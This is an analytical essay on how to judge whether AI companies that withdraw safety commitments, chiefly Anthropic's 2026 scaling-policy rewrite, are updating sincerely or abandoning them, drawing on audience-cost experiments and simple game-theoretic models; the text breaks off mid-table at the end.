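Levendusky and Horowitz tested the effect of new information earlier, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). Levy and colleagues report that 39% of respondents in that study approved of a president who made a threat and then backed down because of new information, compared with 33% for one who never entered the conflict. The difference was small enough to be chance, but backing down did not bring the usual drop in approval.

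Levy and colleagues found a larger effect. A president who backed down from a threat because of new information was 14 points more popular than one who had stayed out all along. When a president broke a promise to stay out, new information removed the penalty but produced no reward, and it repaired only a modest part of the damage to the credibility of future promises.

The "new information" in both experiments combined new intelligence about American interests with military experts' agreement with the new course. Levy and colleagues tested the two separately in a follow-up survey and found that each reduced the penalty, with the intelligence having a slightly larger effect.

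These experiments probably show how much a company with a good reason to revise its policy gains when outsiders can confirm that reason, and overstate what it gains by merely announcing it. Respondents learned about the new information from the survey itself, so they had no cause to doubt it. That gave them grounds to think a sincere president would probably have reversed too, whereas observers of AI companies disagree most about how likely a sincere company would be to reverse. When Anthropic explained its February 2026 rewrite, readers could check for themselves that the US government had lost interest in safety rules, but they largely had to take the company's word that its thresholds had proved ambiguous.

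### Do audiences punish the inconsistency or the policy?

People who disapprove of a reversal may mostly dislike the new policy. Chaudoin (2012) designed an experiment around this question in *Promises or Policies?* A public that never wanted a war, for example, has little reason to punish a leader for not starting one. The history of real crises gives this explanation some support. Quek cites work by Marc Trachtenberg, who examined a dozen great-power confrontations and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them.

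In this story, consistency mattered more than the policy did, based on a rough comparison of the approval figures above. Approval averaged 52% for presidents who kept their word and 35% for those who broke it, a gap of 17 points. The gap between presidents who sent troops (47%) and those who did not (40%) was 7 points.

The withdrawal of a commitment may matter less where people care a lot about the policy itself. Few respondents can have had firm views about one nameless country invading another, whereas the Google employees who protested in 2018 had very firm views about weapons. Someone who thinks AI companies should help defend democracies may have welcomed Google's reversal in 2025, but an average of mostly critical reactions would not show that.

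The penalty for breaking one's word also has to be large compared with the burden of keeping it. Trager and Vavreck (2011) objected in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz had shown that backing down hurts a president, but not whether it hurts more than going to war. They ran two large experiments on representative samples and measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

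The figures from Levy and colleagues also suggest what incentives a president faces after making a threat or a promise. After a threat, sending troops gets 53% approval and staying out gets 29%, so the president has a strong reason to follow through, at least until there are casualties, which the story leaves out. After a promise to stay out, keeping it gets 51% and breaking it gets 41%. If the president has convincing new information, both get 51%, so breaking the promise does not lower approval.

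This result is discouraging for pause commitments, which are supposed to constrain a company. A promise to hold back seems to be less binding than a threat, and a company with a plausible excuse can withdraw the promise with fairly little penalty.

### How much belief a costly promise earns

A reversal matters less if people never much believed the promise. Quek's experiments measured how much people believe signals that carry each of his four kinds of cost: sunk costs, tied hands, installment costs and reducible costs, which the sender recovers by following through.

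In December 2017 he showed 1,707 American adults, also recruited through Mechanical Turk, a dispute in which Country X threatened war unless Country Z left a piece of territory. Each person read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
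|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost raised average credibility by 0.85 points over a free signal, and a high tied-hands cost raised it by 0.46. Low costs of either kind did not raise it. Quek suggests this is because a half-hearted sacrifice may draw attention to the larger one the sender chose not to make.

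The evidence for installment costs is weaker than Quek's abstract implies. Quek claims there that high costs of all four kinds can improve credibility, but an expensive installment signal scored only 0.35 above a free one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.147). It did somewhat better against the low-cost version. Respondents seem to have given less weight to money the sender had not yet spent. OpenAI's 20% compute pledge was also a promise of future spending, so observers who gave it full credit in 2023 judged it more generously than Quek's respondents judged such promises.

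Reducible costs did best, with gains of 0.93 points at low cost and 1.84 at high cost. In this version, the sender got everything back by carrying out the threat, and so had an obvious reason to do it. Real cases are usually less clear-cut. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantanamo, so a war would have done the United States less harm. Quek compares this kind of signal to packing your bags before threatening to move out.

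An AI company can do something similar by building safeguards before its policy requires them. If its security is already strong enough for the next generation of models, it has less to lose by keeping a promise not to release them without that security. This is probably more practical than a forfeitable deposit, and it protects the public even if the company later withdraws the promise.

Ratings in the first column of the table ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, though they should have been about the same, because in all four free versions the sender paid nothing, whatever it did. Quek assigned people to the versions at random, so the wording alone must have moved the average by more than a point, which is more than most of the costs did. This makes it risky to compare one kind of cost with another. Reducible costs gained the most partly because their free version started so low, and at high cost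 their rating was almost the same as that for tied hands.

### Broken promises between two people

None of these experiments follows an audience over time, so they can't show whether trust recovers. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) studied recovery in a game with real money. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If the participant passed it, the experimenters tripled it to $18 and the partner decided how much to send back.

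The 262 participants did not know that the partner was following a script. The partner chose to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round, and participants learned this after each round even if they had kept their money. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a note in which the partner promised to return $12, while the other half received no promise. Both groups saw the partner make the same choices, but only one saw a promise broken.

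The false promises increased trust at first. In the second round, after the partner had already broken one promise, participants who received another were still about 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money than those who had received none. In the third round the two groups were equally wary. As the partner began to behave well, participants who had never been promised anything regained their trust faster, and by the sixth round they were 36 percentage points more likely to pass their money than those who had received promises.

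Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, which is a strong claim to base on an experiment of seven rounds. They extrapolated their long-run gap of 37 points from a fitted model, with a wide margin of error, but the gap was not closing when the experiment ended.

Before the third round, some participants also received a new message in which the partner promised to return $9 every time. This raised the chance of passing money by 58 percentage points among participants who had seen no earlier promise, and by about 7 among those who had already seen two promises broken. The benefit then faded even in the first group, because participants came to trust a partner who kept returning $9 just as much without a promise.

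An apology made no detectable difference. The researchers note that theirs offered neither an explanation nor compensation, so a better one might have helped.

They also worked out what the false promises would have earned a real partner. Averaged across all the later messages, a partner who lied would have made $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one who sent no promise. In the next four rounds, the liar would have made $3.95 a round and the other partner $6.48. The two lies would have gained about $7 in total and lost about $2.50 in each later round, so after three of those rounds the losses would have exceeded the gain. Similarly, an opportunist company will gain from a false promise if it can collect the benefit quickly and does not need the same people's trust for long afterwards.

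Nearly all the participants were between 19 and 22, and they were playing for a few dollars with an anonymous stranger, which limits how well the result applies to AI companies. A more serious problem is that the partner gave no warning, so participants learned that the promise was worthless only after they had decided whether to rely on it. A company that openly withdraws a policy gives people a chance to adjust first, as if the partner had written "I can't return $12 after all" before the participant chose. The findings therefore fit a breach or a lapse better than a withdrawal.

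The experiment also cannot distinguish a lie from a sincere promise that was later reconsidered, because the partner broke each promise within minutes. That distinction probably affects how people react. In four later studies, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) found that people trusted someone more after that person lied to help others, and that intentions mattered far more than deception for trust in a person's goodwill. So people who believe a company changed its policy for the public's benefit may forgive a lot, while people who suspect a commercial motive are likely to react more like the participants who were promised $12.

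### How much of this applies to AI companies?

No published experiment seems to test how people react when an AI company breaks or withdraws a safety commitment, but there is research on related questions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses companies' public disclosures to score them on pledges they made to the US government in 2023, but it measures the companies' conduct, not how people responded to it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey, asked people whether they trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits", which is very close to asking whether the companies are sincere.

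A researcher could ask the same question of people who had just read about a reversal. A useful comparison group would read about a company that released the same model but had never promised anything. The presidential experiments lack this comparison because the president always makes some public commitment at the start.

For now, the main evidence comes from the reversals, and the penalties for them look small. Google's staff could not stop the company's classified contract in 2026. It is harder to tell what investors think of broken promises, because they are also buying a share in a very fast-growing business, and some may prefer a company that is free to keep releasing models.

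Observed penalties can also mislead because companies choose when to reverse a commitment. Levy and colleagues describe this problem in research on presidents. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty for backing down from a threat avoid making it, so heavy penalties rarely appear in the historical record. Similarly, a company whose researchers would resign in large numbers over a broken promise will tend to keep the promise or not make it, so the reversals that happen are disproportionately those that companies expected to bring little penalty.

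Experiments overstate the public reaction to a withdrawn commitment because every participant hears about the reversal. Suppose a company drops a restraint, and its approval falls by 12 points among customers who learn about it. If only one in five customers ever does, its approval among all customers falls by 2.4 points.

Survey respondents also lose nothing by disapproving. An engineer who resigns in protest gives up a salary and perhaps unvested shares, and a customer who leaves has to find another product as good. Disapproval in a survey is therefore a poor guide to how many people will act. But an AI company's staff have far more at stake than people reading about an imaginary war, and a few dozen researchers who are hard to replace may do the company more harm than millions of mildly annoyed members of the public.

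A legislator may feel no annoyance at a well-intentioned reversal but still conclude from it that voluntary rules don't last, and vote for compulsory ones. Rivals may be pleased because they are now under less pressure to keep similar promises. Expertise might make less difference than expected. Quek mentions a study in which members of a political elite judged costly signals much as a national sample did.

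People's reactions can also be a bad guide to what the evidence supports. Quek describes an earlier set of games, played for money, in which senders who were more determined to fight were also more likely to pay a sunk cost. The payment was therefore evidence of the sender's determination, but receivers apparently ignored it, backing down equally often whether or not the sender had paid.

Participants in the trust game trusted a partner who broke two promises less than one who behaved identically but promised nothing. This was reasonable, because the partner gave up nothing by making the promises and any opportunist would have made them. The same reaction would be a mistake if the promise had required a large sacrifice. Someone who now trusts Google less than a company that never restricted its military work is making this mistake, by treating the loss of Project Maven as no greater a sacrifice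 than writing a note promising $12.

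## How can justified updating be told from abandonment?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. This set off the most detailed public argument yet about whether an AI company had updated a safety rule or abandoned it. The people who wrote the new policy answered the people who had relied on the old one, often point by point. In terms of the worked example above, they were mostly arguing about how likely a sincere company would have been to make the same change.

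### The case for version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new policy. He had helped develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but as Zvi points out, he was not at Anthropic when it made its original promises.

Karnofsky and Anthropic argued that a unilateral pause would do more harm than good. If careless developers carried on, the company would fall behind and lose much of its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky added that some close rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He also thought Anthropic would look alarmist, because it could not yet prove its models were dangerous.

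Anthropic had expected to have that proof by the time it needed it. It hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act as well. But the thresholds proved ambiguous. Even a large laboratory trial on biological risks gave unclear results, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Anthropic also doubted that one company could build some of the later safeguards.

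Another argument was that the old policy gave the staff who assessed models a strong reason to find that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could have stopped Anthropic's work for years. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt enormous pressure of this kind, though he didn't think it had led to unreasonable judgements. He had a motive to say this, since it supported the change he wanted. But his statement also casts some doubt on Anthropic's past risk assessments, and an employee would not say such a thing lightly.

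Anthropic said it had always intended the policy to be a "living document". Karnofsky wrote that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable.

### The case against it

Critics' main objection was that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments even if it was later tempted to break them. He had been questioning them because he thought Anthropic had broken an earlier assurance not to push AI capabilities forward.

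The written evidence is thinner. Habryka's best-known example is an online exchange in which someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. Hubinger now says he was describing the policy's conditions, not promising that Anthropic would never change them.

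Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, thought this exchange was a poor example. But according to Zvi, he agreed that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he included himself among those who had acted poorly. The official text gave a similar impression, since it called the policy a public commitment until the rewrite.

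Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the company had meant to show that such rules worked so that lawmakers could adopt them. Nobody has counted how many people joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment, but Thomas's answer makes it likely that some did.

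The critics also said that competition should have surprised nobody. The journalist Garrison Lovely called it "extremely foreseeable" that Anthropic would be unable to keep promises like these, and the record from 2023 mostly supports him. That year, METR suggested that companies include a clause for the case where careful developers slowed down and careless ones rushed ahead. Anthropic's first policy contained only a much narrower exception for an extreme emergency. Anthropic now says it recognised that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. Karnofsky says in defence that he always expected a completely new kind of policy to change radically, and that he had hoped for more political support by now.

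The timing also bothered people, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before any model had triggered a pause, so outsiders will never learn whether it would have paused. Karnofsky answered that a change at the last possible moment would have sent other companies a much worse signal, and that the old rules were distorting Anthropic's safety work every day.

### Two mixed verdicts

Some outsiders thought Anthropic had made the right change but still deserved some criticism. Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their first reaction was rather negative, but that they became more positive after studying the details. They published their analysis with GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but the views were their own.

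Williams and Freund saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pause commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and rely on the escape clause, which would reward it for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and offer something in return. They preferred the third option, but worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would loosen theirs without adopting the new reporting. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

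They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should also think less of what Anthropic offered the public in 2023, because the reversal is less harmful only if the original promise was worth less.

Zvi thanked Anthropic for openly admitting that it would not keep its promises, but still held that it had broken them. In his view, a good reason for breaking a promise does not excuse a company from the consequences. He also reported that essentially nobody thought Anthropic should pause just because it had once said it would, including people who wanted it to pause. Habryka similarly thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he called unworkable, but said the company should never have published it and should be held accountable.

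The two sides were closer than the tone of the argument suggested. Many critics accepted the change itself but objected to the promise, to how employees had described it, and to the suggestion that nothing had been broken.

### What a test has to do

A test for telling an update from an abandonment is useful if, among companies that reverse a restraint, sincere ones would pass it more often than opportunists. Suppose 80% of sincere companies and 40% of opportunists would pass. In the main example above, a reversal left a 57% chance that the company was sincere. Passing the test would raise that to 73%, and failing it would lower it to 31%.

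But opportunists will learn what observers look for. If 75% of them could pass, a pass would raise the figure only from 57% to 59%. The most useful tests are therefore hard to fake. The cases so far suggest seven such tests, all of which an observer can apply without knowing anyone's private intentions.

### Did the company state its grounds in advance?

A sincere company that has named the conditions for revising a rule will mostly revise it when those conditions arise. An opportunist will drop the rule when it becomes too burdensome, whether or not the conditions have been met. A reversal on grounds that the company never stated is therefore more likely to come from an opportunist.

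A company can game this test by stating very broad grounds for change. If it says only that it may update its policy as it learns more, it has allowed for every possible change without telling readers which ones to expect. Anthropic's "living document" language is an example.

Anthropic's October 2024 escape clause about careless rivals was more specific, but the company did not invoke it in 2026. Karnofsky had considered keeping the old policy until the clause applied, but decided against it because he expected that using the clause would alarm nobody and teach other companies that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. He may be right, but the company still acted outside the grounds it had given. As Zvi noted, Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold, whereas the old clause covered responding to another company that had already crossed one.

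### Is the reason new information?

An opportunistic company drops a safety promise because of pressures such as lost revenue and impatient investors, which usually already exist when it makes the promise. A sincere company should have taken those pressures into account before promising, so its later reversals should come mainly from things it could not have known then.

If a company's reason for withdrawing a restraint was foreseeable, the company may have shown poor judgement rather than bad faith, and the test cannot distinguish the two. A company can also present an old pressure as new, which is easiest when the supporting evidence is internal.

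Anthropic's staff stressed different reasons. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Sam Bowman, a researcher there, said the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. Karnofsky stressed the old policy's design flaws most.

Kaplan's reason is the weakest on this test, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Bowman's is somewhat stronger, since nobody could be sure then how governments would act, though a company whose plan depended on their help could have made its promise conditional on that help. The ambiguity of the thresholds looks most like new information, because Anthropic learned about it by running tests over two years and published some of its doubts before the rewrite.

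### Did the change come just before the binding moment?

An opportunistic company benefits from a restraint as long as people believe in it, so it has an incentive to keep it until the last moment, while a sincere company that finds a flaw has no reason to wait.

Thomas said that Anthropic's staff were discussing a policy along these lines as early as January 2025, and that many people inside the company had been able to see a nearly final draft for at least three months. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic improvised the rewrite because its newest model was nearing a threshold. But Karnofsky also wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the high thresholds within two years, so Anthropic made the change before the old commitments constrained it, but when its leaders could already see that they might. Its May 2025 change to the security rules came eight days before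 a major release, so it does much worse on this test.

Companies can game the test by reversing slightly early, because only they know how close their next model is. A company that withdraws early also never faces the pressure that would have best shown how sincere it was. It deserves some credit for candour, but nobody can assume it would have kept its word.

### Does the replacement protect against the same harm?

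A company that adopted a rule to prevent some harm, and still cares about that harm, will look for another way to prevent it after dropping the rule. An opportunistic company wants the freedom that the rule denied it. It may offer a substitute that takes real effort but never stops it from going ahead, and disclosure works well as such a substitute.

Anthropic kept its existing protections, so the question is how it will protect future models. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund put it, the company started from strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. Zvi objected that the new policy has no check that a model must pass before release. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger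 could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

On paper, the replacement is weaker against the worst future harms. How much weaker it is in practice depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. If Williams and Freund were right to doubt that it would, regular risk reports may protect the public better than a promise the company would have evaded.

### Did the company disclose the change before using it?

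A company that hides a reversal keeps getting credit for a restraint it has dropped. A sincere company loses less by being open, and it should want the people relying on the rule to know it has changed. However, disclosure has become weaker evidence of sincerity because secrecy rarely works. Reporters soon found the deletions at Google and OpenAI, so even an opportunistic company now has reason to announce a change.

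A company with good reasons for withdrawing a restraint might still announce the change vaguely, so a better test is whether it names what it has removed. Google and OpenAI did not, whereas Anthropic stated plainly that it would no longer commit to following its full recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic gave no notice, though. It announced version 3.0 on the day the policy took effect, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still allows it to publish a change on the day it takes effect. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when the company had stopped regarding its commitments as firm. Thomas answered that there had been no single moment, and Zvi confirmed that the board had approved the changes only very recently. For about a year, people deciding whether to join Anthropic could read a promise that some of its staff were working to remove. A short notice that the policy was under review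 would have warned them without requiring the company to publish every internal draft.

### Do revisions ever tighten the rules at a cost?

Honest mistakes should go in both directions. If a company's corrections were equally likely to loosen or tighten its rules, four loosenings in a row would happen only one time in sixteen. An opportunist would produce that record almost every time, because it notices only the mistakes that cost it money. (A company that deliberately started with very strict rules might reasonably loosen them more often.)

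A company could most easily game this test by tightening rules that hardly affect its business, such as those on paperwork. Most of the tightening in Anthropic's policy since February 2026 concerned reporting and review, which is useful but places a fairly small burden on the company.

By contrast, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, which delayed that training by at least six weeks. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said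 no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

The delay is probably the best evidence in Anthropic's favour since the rewrite, because the company can't recover the lost time. OpenAI's August pause followed a security breach. Anthropic says its own delay did not, but outsiders have only the company's word for that and for the original schedule. Anthropic also announced the delay 11 days after its stock-market listing, too late to reduce the amount it raised there.

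In April, Zvi promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. A six-week pause is costly, but whether it counts as extended is debatable.

### Does the company act on its own reason?

If a company says it dropped a restraint because of an obstacle, and means it, it should try to remove the obstacle, whereas an opportunist would be happy for it to remain. Anthropic said it could not hold back alone while governments failed to regulate its rivals. If it meant that, it should be seeking rules that bind everyone.

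In March 2026 Williams and Freund found that Anthropic's efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for. Some forum critics went further. One, I.M.J. McInnis, argued that political will depends partly on what developers say, and that Amodei had repeatedly and publicly dismissed the idea of a pause.

Anthropic has since asked for more regulation. In June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. In November, according to Mathur, Amodei proposed letting regulators block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. But he still rejected a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic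 CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

A company risks little by asking for regulation that is unlikely to pass, and it can profit if the rules would burden smaller rivals more. Axios expected accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its own dominance. Proposals that would have stopped the company's own recent releases are therefore better evidence of sincerity than general support for regulation. Anthropic's proposal to give regulators blocking powers partly meets this standard, because regulators could use them against its own models too.

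The same test works badly when acting on the reason is profitable. Google justified its change by citing the need to support national security, then signed a classified contract with the Pentagon. The contract is consistent with that reason, but an opportunist would have signed it too.

### Applying the tests

In the table, "missing" means there is too little public evidence to judge, and "disputed" means informed people disagree about the evidence there is.

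| | Google's AI Principles (2025) | OpenAI's usage policy (2024) | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Anthropic's version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds stated in advance? | No specific grounds known | Missing | Partly: the first version was a trial | Partly: a clause about rivals existed, but its conditions had not arisen |
| New information? | Partly: AI had spread widely, but military demand was known in 2018 | Partly: the DARPA project was new, the vagueness of "military" was not | Mostly not: OpenAI had rivals in 2023 | Disputed: thresholds proved ambiguous, but competition was foreseeable |
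| Clear of the binding moment? | Probably: the classified contract came 14 months later | Probably not: the DARPA work had already begun | Missing | Disputed: before it, but with it in view |
| Equal protection against the same harm? | No: a general weighing of benefits and risks | Partly: the ban on weapons stayed | Disputed: safeguards must still exceed the rival's | Yes for present models; disputed for future ones |
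| Disclosed before use? | No: the announcement did not mention the deletion | No: reporters found it | Yes | Yes, but without notice |
| Costly tightening? | Missing | Missing: it later required human review in sensitive areas, at unknown cost | Partly: a two-week training pause, after a breach | Yes: a delay of at least six weeks, on the company's own account |
| Acts on its own reason? | Yes, but profitably | Yes, but profitably | Missing: no known use of the new clause | Partly: it has sought binding rules since June 2026 |

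Google's change and OpenAI's usage policy change look most like abandonment. Both companies left readers to discover what had been removed, and neither is known to have since sacrificed anything for the sake of the reason it gave. OpenAI's case is slightly better on substance, because it kept its ban on weapons, but worse on timing.

The Preparedness Framework is the hardest to judge. OpenAI published the new clause and kept its rule, so the judgment depends largely on whether and how OpenAI ever uses the clause. Anthropic's version 3.0 does best of the four, although it dropped the most demanding promise. It does well on disclosure and on later actions that required sacrifice, but less well on whether Anthropic should have foreseen the problem.

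The tests overlap, so passes should not be added up as if they were separate evidence. A company with a skilled communications team might announce a change early, explain it well and offer an impressive replacement, all as part of one plan. Three independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise a 57% chance of sincerity to 91%. If all three came from that one plan, they would count for about as much as a single pass, which would raise the chance to 73%.

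Tests that a company can pass only by giving something up should also count for more, because an opportunistic company can write a frank explanation in an afternoon but can't get back six weeks of training time. An observer who could ask only one question about a reversal should probably ask what the company has since given up for the same goal.

### Why a justified reversal can still lower trust

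A company can be right to change a rule and still be less believable the next time it makes a promise. This loss of trust is fair, because engineers and legislators rely on a promise to avoid depending on the company's later judgement. When the company breaks the promise, even for good reasons, it shows that they still depend on that judgement.

Suppose an observer is certain that a company is sincere but doesn't know whether it is strict or flexible. A strict company keeps 95% of its promises, while a flexible one reconsiders each promise when that promise constrains it and keeps 60%. If the observer considers the two kinds equally likely, they put the chance that the company will keep its next promise at about 78%.

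Then the company reverses a restraint. Flexible companies do this eight times as often as strict ones, so the chance that the company is strict falls from 50% to 11%. The observer now sees a 64% chance that the company will keep its next promise, without ever having doubted its sincerity.

A withdrawal would lower confidence in a company's sincerity less if a strict company would also have reversed, for instance because conditions it had written down in advance had been met. This is one reason a company's stated grounds matter even when the new policy is clearly better.

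Zvi argued that the rewrite made coordination harder among AI companies and with governments, since each has to judge whether the others will keep an agreement once it becomes burdensome. Habryka wanted Anthropic to say that it intended to do things, not that it was "committed" to them. The company would then get less credit for its plans, but it would also make fewer commitments that it could break.

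Karnofsky feared that harsh reactions would make companies afraid to admit mistakes and fix rules that don't work. That risk is real, because a company blamed for correcting a mistake has a reason to hide its next correction. Observers can reduce the risk by blaming the company for the original mistake instead. In Habryka's view, Anthropic's mistake was to publish a promise in 2023 that it was unlikely to keep, and to let its employees describe that promise as firm. Blaming the company for this gives it a reason to promise less next time.

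## Can a restraint that may be withdrawn ever show sincerity?

If companies took Habryka's advice and promised less, outsiders might lose very little, because a promise that a company can drop at will may never have given them any information. Obsolete raised this doubt in its May 2025 article on Anthropic, asking "what does a commitment mean if it can be walked back without public scrutiny?"

A sceptic can argue that if companies can withdraw a restraint without penalty, opportunists will adopt it, benefit from being believed, and withdraw it when it would constrain them. Sincere companies will adopt it too, so the likelihood ratio for adoption is 1 and an observer learns nothing about sincerity from it.

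The argument assumes that a company gets the benefits of a restraint before the restraint begins to bind, and some benefits clearly do come that early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. If Anthropic dropped such a practice a year after they joined, it would still have had a year of their work.

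Patell and Guest, who apply the same argument to governments, conclude that a public commitment reassures rivals only if even a very aggressive government would lose more by breaking it than it expects to gain. So the argument fails if the loss from withdrawal is large enough.

### What withdrawal has to cost

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to any company, and the company gets all of it before the restraint binds. Until then, the restraint costs 4, for instance through paying for outside testing and refusing small contracts. Once it binds, keeping it means giving up 9 in profit. An opportunist bears the full loss of 9, while a sincere company values the protection itself at 5, so its net loss is 4. Withdrawing the restraint costs R, the company's total losses from the reactions of angry staff, customers and regulators.

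Suppose R is 3. The opportunist loses 4 at first and 3 more when it withdraws, but it gains 10, so it adopts the restraint. The sincere company also adopts it, but when the restraint binds, it withdraws too, because it would lose 3 by withdrawing and 4 by keeping the restraint.

Suppose R is 8. The opportunist would lose 4 + 8 = 12, more than it would gain from being believed, so it doesn't adopt the restraint. The sincere company loses 4 + 4 = 8, so it adopts the restraint and keeps it. Adoption by itself now distinguishes the sincere companies, even though every company is still free to withdraw.

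| Cost of withdrawing (R) | Opportunist | Sincere company |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Adopts, then withdraws | Adopts, then withdraws |
| Between 4 and 6 | Adopts, then withdraws | Adopts and keeps |
| Above 6 | Does not adopt | Adopts and keeps |

In the first two rows, the sceptic is right that adopting a restraint doesn't show sincerity. In the second row, though, an observer can still tell sincere companies from insincere ones by waiting until the restraint binds. Most AI restraints probably belong in the first two rows, since companies that have reversed theirs so far seem to have suffered little for it.

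Observers can get the effect of a higher R themselves by extending trust more slowly. Suppose they give a company half the credit when it adopts the restraint and the other half once it has kept the restraint under pressure. Even if R is still 3, an opportunist that withdraws would lose 7 to gain 5, so it has no reason to adopt the restraint. The sincere company still gives up 8 to gain 10. Holding back half the credit therefore works as well as raising R from 3 to 8, and it needs no law or contract. This is easier for some observers than for others. A legislator can postpone a decision on regulation for a year, but an engineer has to either join a company or not.

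R can also fall before the restraint binds, the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) points out that a rising state has reason to cooperate while others can still punish it, whatever its aims. An AI company might similarly face an R of 8 while it depends on the goodwill of a few hundred researchers, and an R of 3 once it has billions in revenue. An opportunist that foresaw the fall would have adopted the restraint. A sincere company that didn't foresee it would lose less by withdrawing the restraint than by keeping it once the restraint binds.

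### The price of rigidity

A sincere company sometimes has good reasons to withdraw a restraint, and a heavy penalty for withdrawal would fall on it too. That is a reason not to make the penalty as heavy as possible.

Let q be the probability that a sincere company will have to withdraw for a good reason, such as discovering that its rule makes models more dangerous. At R = 8, it pays 4 at the start, then 4 if it can keep the restraint or 8 if it can't. Its expected cost is

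4 + 4(1 − q) + 8q = 8 + 4q

This exceeds 10 when q is above one half, and then the sincere company stays out as well. With a heavier penalty, it stays out at lower values of q, above one quarter when R = 12 and above one tenth when R = 24.

A penalty just above 6 would deter the opportunist and still leave the sincere company willing to adopt the restraint, however likely it was to need to withdraw it. Nobody can set the penalty that precisely, because nobody knows what being believed is worth to an opportunist. If it were worth 12 instead of 10, the penalty R would have to be above 8. If it were worth more than 13, no penalty would keep the opportunist out, because it could adopt the restraint, keep it at a total loss of 13, and still gain overall.

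The sincere company also has little room for error, because it gives up at least 8 to gain 10. Yoder thinks this is typical of attempts to reassure. A state that wants to look tough can often find a signal that a determined state loses nothing by sending, but even honest senders lose something by sending most signals of good intentions, so some of them have a reason to stay silent.

### Escape clauses

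Economists have studied the same trade-off in monetary policy. A government that promises low inflation may later be tempted to break its promise to boost employment temporarily. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, models a government that delegates the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times, overruling isn't worth the penalty, so the banker's policy stands. After an extreme shock, overruling would be worth the penalty, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. The best penalty in the model is above zero but finite.

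Rosendorff and Milner (2001) apply similar reasoning to trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Governments that agree to low tariffs can't foresee when a domestic industry will press hard for protection. An escape clause lets a government raise a tariff temporarily if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. If the penalty is too light, governments use the clause all the time. If it is too heavy, a government under strong pressure may abandon the whole agreement. When a government uses the clause, the others only need to see that it took the penalty, not judge how much pressure it was under.

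The numbers above show why the price matters. Suppose R is 8 and a good reason to withdraw the restraint arises six times in ten for both sincere and opportunist companies. An outside body can confirm whether such a reason has arisen.

| Rule | Sincere company's expected cost | Opportunist's expected cost |
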